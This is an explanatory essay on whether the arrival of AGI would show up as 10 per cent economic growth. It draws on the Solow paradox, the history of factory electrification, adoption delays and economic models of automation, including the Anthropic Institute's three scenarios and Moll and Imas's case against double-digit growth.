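In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. On a measure that adjusts for the quality of labour and capital, growth in American total factor productivity did slow, from about 1.4 per cent a year between 1890 and 1966 to almost nothing between 1966 and 1989.

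Productivity growth did eventually speed up. Output per hour in American private business grew by 1.5 per cent a year from 1990 to 1995 and by about 2.5 per cent a year from 1995 to 1998, and growth stayed high until about 2004. In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute, a research group whose academic advisers Solow chaired, traced nearly all of the acceleration to six industries. One was retail, where Walmart had reorganised its shops and warehouses and competitors had to copy it. Computers were part of that reorganisation, but buying computers alone would not have let competitors catch up.

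Besides slow learning, another possible explanation for the delay is that American businesses had too few computers in 1987 to raise total output much, however well they used them. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 1994 that computers made up only about 2 per cent of American business capital.

Growth sped up within about ten years of 1987, so it would have been premature to conclude that year that computers didn't matter. But the increase was only about one percentage point, and a rich country growing at 2 per cent needs eight more percentage points to reach Nadella's 10 per cent. The delay explains why growth was slow in 1987, but not why it never came near 10 per cent afterwards.

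### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David answered Solow in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He argued that electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity, because factories gained little from it until their owners rebuilt them.

A factory of the early 1880s usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and how leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

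American factories probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but the work inside stayed the same.

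In the later 1890s some manufacturers began arranging their machines in groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft ("group drive"). The last step was to give every machine its own motor ("unit drive"). Factories no longer needed strong walls and ceilings to hold up the shafts, so firms could build lighter, single-storey plants and place the machines in the order they were used. Materials moved through faster, and one department could shut down for changes while the rest kept running.

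| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3 per cent | A motor in place of the steam engine |
| 1899 | Under 5 per cent | The same, with some group drive |
| 1919 | Just over 50 per cent | Group drive |
| 1929 | 78 per cent | A shift to unit drive |

The gains from electrifying factories were small for about three decades. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year before 1919 and more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few isolated inventions can't explain it. Devine's tables show that factory output rose by 64 per cent over that decade, while hours of work fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by only 8 per cent.

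Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to electric motors. Their old plants still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Large steam engines were also cheaper to run than motors until the price of electricity fell sharply after about 1914, as regional power companies built big central stations. And before 1885, most motors produced less than one horsepower. Adoption looks slow partly because owners were waiting for better motors and cheaper electricity.

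Rising wages, as well as electricity, contributed to the surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen 50 to 70 per cent more than prices over the previous decade. Firms had to make better use of expensive workers. David and Wright think this change and the new factories reinforced each other, so the 1920s don't show how much growth a new source of power brings by itself.

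The case fits the claim that a major technology can take 35 years to show up in productivity, but it gives less support to the idea that growth then becomes enormous. TFP across the American private economy rose by only about 22 per cent over the 1920s, or 2 per cent a year, because farms and many services gained much less than factories.

### What holds AI back

Nadella described the same kind of rebuilding in the interview with Patel in which he proposed his test. Before spreadsheets and email, he said, a multinational company made its forecasts by fax. Somebody collected the faxes and sent round a memo for people to add numbers, and the forecast came out perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Then somebody emailed a spreadsheet for everyone to edit, and the whole process changed. He expects AI to change office work in the same way and compares the task with "lean" manufacturing, in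 which firms examine a production process from end to end and remove waste. He said that working out the new patterns "is going to take time".

Reorganisation also costs money. A firm that wants AI to handle its orders may have to tidy its customer records, connect old software to new, retrain staff and run both systems side by side for a while. Measured productivity can fall during this period, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

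Law adds a delay that a firm can't remove by spending more. Nadella argued that the world's legal systems assume human beings who own property, have rights and can be held liable. In his view, nobody can deploy a powerful AI unless a person takes responsibility for what it does, and no society would accept "AI did that" as a defence. Patel objected that one of the world's many societies might have more permissive laws. If a permissive country gained a lot from AI, others would be under pressure to follow. But permissive laws elsewhere would do much less to speed up AI adoption in local services such as medicine, because a hospital in Ohio has to obey Ohio law.

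Customers and managers also have to trust the results. Radiology shows how hard it is to tell whether distrust or something else keeps people in their jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, a view he has withdrawn. The magazine Prospect reports that since 2016 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has deployed more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and hired 55 per cent more radiologists. Patients and insurers may want a doctor's signature, the models may do only part of the job, or cheaper scans may have led doctors to order more of them.

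Finally, there may not be enough computing power. In February 2025, Nadella agreed with Patel's suggestion that computing power would be the main bottleneck if AI were about to transform the world economy. Eighteen months later it was still scarce. Patel (2026) writes in the summary of a podcast discussion, *Dylan Patel*, that OpenAI and Anthropic are on course to control most of the world's usable supply within a few years, because they can earn more from it and so outbid everyone else. If AI developers use much of that supply to train new models, less is left for banks and insurers that want to run existing ones.

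These remarks by Nadella weaken his own test. If offices take years to reorganise and courts take years to settle who is liable, growth would stay ordinary for years after somebody built AGI. Slow growth in 2025 therefore couldn't show that a developer's claim to have built AGI was false.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should expect AI to be like electricity or the internet, with profound effects that arrive gradually. They regard their forecast for jobs as bolder than most economists'.

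The spread of AI can be divided into three parts: the invention of a method, its application in a product, and adoption by users. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* splits adoption into an early and a late stage, making four steps. Narayanan gives an example of each in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on them is an application. Early adoption is a person using the editor to make a simple app. In late adoption, organisations, laws and habits adapt to the technology, and Narayanan's example is software tailored to each individual.

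Different factors limit the speed of each step. A lab can improve a model in months, but turning it into a dependable product takes longer, and users then have to learn what it is good for. The last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many parties to agree. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. Better computers have been available the whole time, so a more capable one would not have helped much.

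For this reason they don't think improvements in AI will remove the barriers, and they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly. They tell readers not to become more sympathetic to their view just because one new model is disappointing. A breakthrough shouldn't count against it either. Their position is therefore unusually robust to news about AI, but also hard to test with such news.

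Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI improves its own design. In 2025 they thought developers were nowhere near this, but evidence from 2026 makes that view harder to defend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that work on well-defined tasks was going twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites this result and Anthropic's own estimate that its model Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster work in an AI lab doesn't change the rules in hospitals.

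### Patel's reply

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He says firms weren't using AI more widely because the models couldn't do the work.

Patel borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. Skilled and enterprising immigrants find a place in a new economy quickly, without anyone redesigning it for them, and an AI with human abilities should be able to do the same. Patel adds that an AI ought to be easier for a firm to take on than a person. It could read all of the firm's messages and documents in minutes and absorb what other copies of itself had learned there. Hiring a person is also risky, because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones. A firm that was happy with one copy of an AI could order a hundred more and know they would be just as good.

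Patel thought AI models lacked the ability to learn on the job. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and that the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day. He thought employers value people because they don't need a new training programme for each task.

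His other evidence was the AI labs' revenue, which he estimated was ten thousand times smaller than the tens of trillions of dollars that office and professional workers earn each year. That exaggerates the gap. If these workers earn 30 trillion dollars, a ten-thousandth of that is 3 billion, and OpenAI alone took in more than that in 2025. The labs' revenue was closer to a thousandth of the workers' earnings. That is still tiny, but competition can keep revenue low however capable the AI is.

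The comparison with immigrants is a good one, but it also weakens his argument. An excellent foreign surgeon may still need years of exams and supervised training to get the licence the law requires before an American hospital can employ them. An immigrant can also be sued or dismissed, and usually fills a job that already exists, whereas an employer who wants to replace half a department with AI has to decide who will supervise the work and who will answer for it.

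Still, Patel's explanation fits Epoch AI's office trials better than slow adoption does. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic effect lagged behind its benchmark scores because people still had to find and fix its mistakes. Epoch AI's staff began using AI for basic charts soon after a model could make them reliably, and they faced no legal or regulatory obstacles. But they like trying new models, so their office is an unusually favourable setting for fast adoption.

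In December 2025 Patel expected AGI within ten or twenty years. By November 2026 he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind, because AI research also has many problems whose solutions are easy to check.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still attributes AI's limited usefulness to gaps in its abilities. He says that existing models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do his video editor's job. But he has changed his mind about how AI will overcome this. A year earlier, he found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build AGI. He now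 expects narrow skill at AI research to produce the missing general abilities. If he is right, AGI could arrive soon and spread fast, and slow growth in the early 2030s would be strong evidence against any claim that AGI already existed.

### Delays that better AI would shorten

The delays Patel describes are partly different from those Narayanan and Kapoor describe. An AI that learned like a person would greatly shorten some of these delays and leave others almost unchanged.

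| Cause of delay | Would better AI shorten it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how a firm works | Mostly | An AI could read the firm's records in minutes |
| Checking the AI's work | Mostly | Reliable work needs less checking, though a track record takes time |
| Reorganising the work | Partly | AI can write the new software, but managers and staff have to agree on the changes |
| Too little computing power | Partly | Efficient models need less, but people still have to build data centres and power stations |
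| Licences and liability | Hardly | Legislatures and courts decide at their own pace |
| Customers who prefer a person | Hardly | Better work doesn't make the worker human |

Suppose a technology would normally take 20 years to spread, with 15 years of delays that AI can shorten and 5 years of delays that it can't. If AI makes the first set of delays ten times shorter, the total falls to 6.5 years. Even if AI eliminated them, the technology would still take 5 years to spread. These numbers assume that one set of delays begins when the other ends. If both run at the same time, for example because firms reorganise while the courts deliberate, the total is normally 15 years and falls to 5 with the same tenfold speedup.

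New firms could shorten the process further. Many factories of the 1920s got the full benefit of electricity because their owners built them from scratch. Similarly, a new company designed around AI has no old departments to reorganise, and it can win customers from established firms without persuading their managers to adopt AI. It still needs computing power and any licences the work requires, so new firms will probably speed adoption most in fields such as software and marketing and least in medicine.

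### Adoption so far

AI has reached users faster than almost any earlier product. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release in November 2022, which, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, was years faster than Instagram or Netflix. In August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that about 40 per cent used generative AI, which produces text or images. By comparison, about 20 per cent had used the internet two years after it opened to the mass market, and about the same share had used personal computers after three years.

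Narayanan and Kapoor think such comparisons are misleading. Instagram was of little use until a user's friends had joined, and Netflix had a limited catalogue and required a subscription, while anybody with a browser could try ChatGPT out of curiosity. They also pointed out that ChatGPT's users had only doubled, to 200 million, in the year or so after the initial rush. Growth has since picked up, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

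Their better argument is about how people use AI once they have it, which they sum up as "deployment is not diffusion". Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but many used it to type up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Narayanan estimates that Americans used generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week.

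Another of their examples shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can disappear. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to such a model automatically when a question seemed to need it, and use rose dramatically. Millions of people did not have to learn anything new, because OpenAI had redesigned the menu.

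Firms adopted AI more slowly than individuals did. In the Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of American businesses that used AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. All these surveys predate the models of 2026, so they probably understate current use.

Figures from 2026 show very deep use of AI at the companies that build it, where one would most expect it. Claude's growing share of the research at Anthropic is one example. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Researchers at these companies don't need a regulator's permission to use the models. Their experience suggests that adoption can take only months once an AI is good enough and nothing else is in the way, but it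 is weak evidence of how long a school or a hospital would need.

AI appears to be spreading faster than electric motors did. In 1889, six years after the first factory motor, motors supplied only about 0.3 per cent of the power for American factory machinery. Late 2026 is only four years after ChatGPT's release. The measures are quite different, since an hour in which somebody consults a chatbot isn't equivalent to an hour of a machine's work. But factories had to buy motors and wire their buildings, whereas a new model reaches every existing user on the day of its release. A 35-year delay would be surprising for AI, though this doesn't make a two-year delay likely.

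### A delay without a limit

Someone who believes that AGI already exists can use this history to explain why growth is still ordinary, but the explanation works equally well if they are wrong. A person who called GPT-4 AGI in 2023 could have cited Solow and the dynamo too, and could still cite them in 2040.

Narayanan and Kapoor give only a rough timeline of decades. When other forecasters press them to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline because they think the outcome depends too much on people's choices. This is reasonable for them, since they aren't claiming that AGI exists and doubt that anyone would know for certain even afterwards. Someone who does claim that AGI exists, and wants to be taken seriously, needs to be more specific about timing.

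Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to take five to eight years to break through in the productivity figures, compared with fifteen for computers. Stephen Messer has spent a decade building an AI company, so he has a stake in this forecast, but it is specific enough to test. If the years are counted from ChatGPT's release, productivity should take off between late 2027 and late 2030.

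If there is a limit on how long fast growth can take to follow AGI, each year of slow growth is evidence against a claim that AGI has already arrived. Suppose somebody is 50 per cent confident that AGI arrived in 2026, and thinks that, if it did, fast growth is equally likely to begin at any time in the next 20 years. Suppose too that growth never becomes fast without AGI. If growth is still slow after 5 years, their confidence should fall to 43 per cent. It should be 33 per cent after 10 years, 20 per cent after 15 and zero after 20. Without a limit, their confidence can stay at 50 per cent for ever, because no growth figure could be evidence against the claim.

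## Whether automating most work would make growth that fast

The second premise of the growth test is that output would rise enormously once the delays were over and firms everywhere used AI for whatever it does well. Slow growth at that point would count against AGI only if this premise is true. Economists disagree about how large the rise would be. Two of the best-known estimates differ by a factor of ten although they use the same formula, and some models of full automation put no upper limit on growth.

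### The share of work affected and the saving on it

The formula multiplies the share of output that a technology affects by the saving it brings to estimate the rise in productivity. On the imaginary island, bread accounts for 80 per cent of spending and haircuts for 20 per cent. If a better oven cuts the cost of bread by 10 per cent, the island's productivity rises by about 8 per cent. The same saving on haircuts would raise it by only 2 per cent. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. It is an approximation, accurate for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs.

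In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the rule to estimate how much AI would add to total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 per cent of GDP, firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those, and they would save 27 per cent of the labour cost each time. Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the cost of such tasks, so the gain is

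$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 = 0.0066$$

or about 0.7 per cent in a decade. In the same year Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher values into the same formula and got 6.8 per cent.

| Input, in per cent | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23 | 50 | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour cost | 27 | 40 | 1.5 |
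| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5 | 57 | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 | 6.8 | About 10 |

The largest source of disagreement is the share of tasks that AI could affect. If Acemoglu had changed only that figure, to 60 per cent, his estimate would have been 2 per cent. The second largest is the share of those tasks worth automating, while the figures for labour's share are almost the same. The dispute is therefore mainly about what AI can do and what it costs, and much less about how an economy works.

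Even a gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, and the formula limits how much larger the gain can be. If AI could do every task, firms used it for all of them and it cost nothing, Aghion and Bunel's figure for labour's share would give a gain of 57 per cent. Over ten years that adds about 4.6 percentage points a year, which is too little to lift a rich country from 2 per cent growth to 10. But the formula is a rule for small changes, so it can't describe an economy that no longer needed human labour, which would be very different from the one the weights come from.

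### When machines can do all the work

The formula also leaves out what firms do with the money they save. In an ordinary economy, a firm that keeps buying machines runs short of people to operate them, so a baker who gains a lot from a second oven gains little from a tenth. Labour is probably the only important input that an economy can't easily increase as it grows, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*. If machines could do everything people do, including making more machines, a shortage of labour would no longer limit growth.

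Suppose a machine worker costs 100,000 dollars and produces 60,000 dollars' worth of output a year, and that 5 per cent of machine workers wear out each year. An economy with 100 of them produces 6 million dollars. If it reinvests a quarter of that, it can buy 15 new ones. Five wear out, so it ends the year with 110 and has grown by 10 per cent. It can do the same the next year, because the 110th machine worker is as useful as the first. If *s* is the share of output reinvested, *y* the yearly output of a machine worker, *c* its cost and δ the share that wears out, growth is

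$$g = s\,\frac{y}{c} - \delta$$

If a machine worker cost 50,000 dollars, growth would be 25 per cent a year. At 300,000 dollars, the economy could only replace worn-out machines and would not grow. Full automation therefore makes very fast growth possible but does not guarantee it, since much depends on the price of the machines and how long they last. Computers go out of date quickly, and if 20 per cent of the machine workers needed replacing each year, growth would be only 10 per cent even at 50,000 dollars each.

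Research could speed up growth further. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with three inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer effects, the dynamo because it led to many other inventions and the microscope because it made research more productive. If AI is like the microscope, each machine worker will produce more over time. In the example above, if output per machine worker rose by 2 per cent a year, growth in the number of machine workers would increase from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent after ten years.

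Ideas can speed up growth because everybody can use the same one. A second bakery needs its own oven but not its own recipe. Doubling the number of machine workers doubles the number of bakeries, and if some of the machines do research, every bakery also gets better recipes, so output more than doubles. In a report published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson traces a similar loop through history, in which more ideas supported more people, who had more ideas. Rich people no longer have more children when their incomes rise, but the owners of AI could use higher profits to build more AI.

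Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case for "explosive" growth, which usually means about 30 per cent a year. They found that none of nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, decisively ruled it out. They still thought high confidence was unwarranted, and gave about even odds to widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century. Because this forecast covers the rest of the century, it is compatible with ordinary growth throughout the 2030s.

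These models describe an economy in which machines work without people. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* tests how much that matters by comparing simulated economies where AI is autonomous with ones where it remains a tool. Autonomy added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. The median was 2.6 points, so a minority of very fast simulations pulled up the average.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

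Suppose the island's bakers learn to bake twice as much bread in an hour, while a haircut takes as long as ever. Barbers' pay has to keep up with bakers' pay, or the barbers would leave to bake. A haircut that used to cost as much as five loaves now costs ten. If islanders want more haircuts to go with their extra bread, some bakers also have to become barbers. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and it is now called Baumol's cost disease. Work that is slow to improve takes up an increasing share of an economy's spending and labour, which holds back overall growth.

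Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything. Research may also have bottlenecks. An AI might design a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but testing them could still require following patients for five years.

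In a hypothetical economy, half of all working hours go to designing buildings and half to constructing them, and every building needs both in fixed proportion. If machines do all the design at no cost, the designers can become builders. Output doubles because twice as many people construct buildings, but then it stops rising. If the doubling takes 20 years, it adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. A rich country growing at 2 per cent would grow at 5.5 per cent for two decades and then return to 2 per cent.

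If a share *s* of the work is automated at no cost and people must still do the rest, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Automating 90 per cent of the work therefore makes the economy ten times as large. An economy that would otherwise grow at 2 per cent a year must automate 53 per cent of its work over ten years to grow at 10 per cent a year instead, because it would end the decade about 2.1 times as large as it would have been.

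Fixed proportions are an extreme case. With unlimited free design, firms could plan buildings that need less labour on site, perhaps by making more of the parts in factories. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution. It is zero when proportions are fixed. At 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of design leads firms to use about 5 per cent more of it for each hour of construction. If σ is the elasticity and is below 1, output rises to

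$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

times its old level when a share *s* of the work becomes free. The table below shows what happens when machines take over half of all work, first at half the old cost and then for nothing.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the work costs half as much | Output if the work is free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.33 times | 2 times |
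| 0.5 | 1.37 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 1.39 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | No limit |

The elasticity hardly matters when the saving is moderate, but it matters a great deal as the cost of machine work approaches zero. Economists don't know its value well. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. At 0.5, automating half of all work over 20 years would add 7.2 percentage points a year to growth instead of 3.5.

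Jones and Tonetti (2026) study past automation and find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people on individual tasks, so an economy gains whenever it moves a task from people to machines. But the tasks that people still do are "weak links" that hold back the rest. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

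The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* makes a related objection, that models of full automation produce explosive growth only under knife-edge assumptions. If machines can do everything, each new one is as useful as the last, but if people must still do even a little essential work, extra machines eventually stop helping. This is a good argument against growth that accelerates for ever, but a much weaker one against a few decades of very fast growth. Even if human and machine work were needed in fixed proportions, and people had to do 1 per cent of the work, the economy could still become 100 times as large, which would take 48 years at 10 per cent a year.

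### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and Jones wrote their paper with three co-authors for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Their model combines the cost savings in Hulten's theorem with weak links, extra investment and unemployment, and covers the United States up to the start of 2030. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 per cent of workers. The paper gives three scenarios and attaches no probabilities to them.

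| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
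| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy passes Nadella's 10 per cent growth threshold while AI does 30 per cent of all tasks, or almost half of today's cognitive work. If "most" work in OpenAI's Charter means work that AI has taken over, an economy could pass the growth test well before AI met the definition. If it means work that AI is able to do, the scenario is borderline, because AI can affect exactly half of all tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes AI in this scenario as more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, so the answer would depend largely on whether physical work counts.

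Hulten's theorem accounts for less than half of the 32 per cent gain in GDP relative to its path without AI. Multiplying labour's 60 per cent share of income by the 30 per cent of tasks automated and the saving on each gives a TFP gain of about 14 per cent, close to the model's exact figure of 13.4. Much of the rest comes from investment, because automation makes capital more profitable and the economy ends up with 56 per cent more of it. The gain in GDP would be 21 per cent if the supply of capital responded much less to higher returns, and 43 per cent if firms could get any amount of capital at an unchanged return.

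The growth rate is so high mainly because the gains come in a short period. GDP rises by 40 per cent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10 per cent a year, with the fastest growth at the end. The MIT Stone Center calculates that the TFP gain averages only 2.1 percentage points a year when spread over the six years from 2024. Growth of 15 per cent could continue for a while after 2030. But AI would already be doing nearly half of the cognitive work, so growth from automating that work would run out within years unless robots began to take over physical work.

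All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 per cent of tasks and people used it for those tasks about a tenth of the time, so it was involved in about 1.4 per cent of all work. That is below the 4.6 per cent that Acemoglu's inputs imply for the mid-2030s, and far below the 30 per cent that Aghion and Bunel's imply. Almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. In 2026, an economy heading for 15 per cent growth would therefore have looked much like one heading for 2.4 per cent.

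Research adds little to growth in the extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. The model gives research a fixed share of GDP, so research spending grows with the economy, but new ideas get harder to find and take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a likely lower bound, because in their model better research doesn't lead to better AI. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought it underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment.

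### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

One of those reviewers, the economist Ben Moll, has since set out the case against growth of 10 per cent with another economist, Alex Imas. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that standard theory allows growth to explode too. But they think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5 per cent is a much more reasonable baseline. They say that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

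1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology advances explosively.

The second assumption covers most of the weak links. Some jobs are too messy to automate fully, some products need scarce physical inputs such as land, and people pay for some services because another person provides them. Imas addresses the third assumption in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (Ghosts of Electricity), where he examines whether displaced workers might spend so little that the economy shrinks. He finds the necessary conditions too extreme to be realistic, but thinks weaker demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

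The assumptions on the list are more convincing as requirements for lasting growth than for a short burst. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario has growth of 15 per cent with hardly any help from research, so the fifth assumption isn't necessary for a year or two of double-digit growth. The scenario also includes weak links, with an elasticity of 0.5, and leaves physical work to people. It does require rapid automation and the investment to go with it.

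Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year makes a country twice as rich in 15 years, which already sounds like a lot, and growth of 16.6 per cent would make it ten times as rich. The exercise is a useful check on casual talk of 15 per cent growth, but it relies on people's sense of what is plausible, which they acquired in economies growing at 2 per cent. Their baseline of 4.7 per cent is close to what the public expects. When Korinek and colleagues ran the survey answers of 3,259 American adults through their model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 5.3 per cent.

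Moll has bet 40,000 dollars on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he loses if American GDP per person rises by at least 15 per cent within a year by the end of 2033. Output has to exceed its previous peak by that much, so a rebound from a slump wouldn't count. Andrew Ho put up another 200,000 dollars on Moll's side, against 60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll.

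At odds of four to one, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20 per cent. The two sides might therefore disagree less than the stakes suggest, since someone who put the chance at 25 per cent and someone who put it at 15 per cent could take opposite sides of the bet. Moll could also win if growth peaked at 12 per cent, which would pass Nadella's test.

### What people want and what they can check

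Most of these models are about how much an economy could produce. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle asks what people would want to buy. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second, but they didn't respond by spending most of their income on light. Electricity generation is now about 2 per cent of British GDP and printing 0.5 per cent, though the economy could hardly function without either. Coyle expects AGI's share of GDP to fall similarly as its work gets cheaper, while people spend more on what is still scarce, such as trust, human relationships and handmade goods.

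This is Baumol's effect from the buyer's side. It explains why cheap thinking alone can't drive growth forever, but it doesn't show that growth would stay slow in the meantime. In the free-design example, design's share of spending falls to zero, yet output doubles. How fast the economy grows during that change depends on how quickly design becomes free and whether people want twice as many buildings.

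Checking AI's work may be one of the scarce things. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work is falling exponentially, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time, which isn't getting more plentiful. They point out that people can judge the results of the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, pictures and short pieces of code, in seconds.

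If a contract used to take a lawyer five hours to write and an AI's draft takes an hour to check, the lawyer can handle at most five times as many contracts, however fast the AI drafts them. If the AI becomes reliable enough that the lawyer checks only one contract in five, the limit rises to 25 times. So the limit depends on how much of the AI's work people can trust without checking. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can do the checking, because two AIs may share the same blind spots. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge, which accepted far more freelance work than human judges did, is an example of the problem.

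Firms could also skip the checks to save money. Catalini and colleagues think this will often be profitable for a firm even when it harms everyone else, and they fear a "Hollow Economy" in which measured output grows explosively but brings little real benefit. Slow checking would then lead to worse products, while measured growth could still be fast.

### The case for faster growth

People who expect explosive growth have tried adding bottlenecks to their models. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use GATE, Epoch AI's model of investment, AI progress and growth. In GATE, world growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of all tasks. The model's elasticity of substitution is about 0.6, close to the Anthropic Institute's, so the result doesn't come from ignoring weak links. Potlogea and Ho then allowed for developers who capture only part of the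 value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't change jobs at all. Growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

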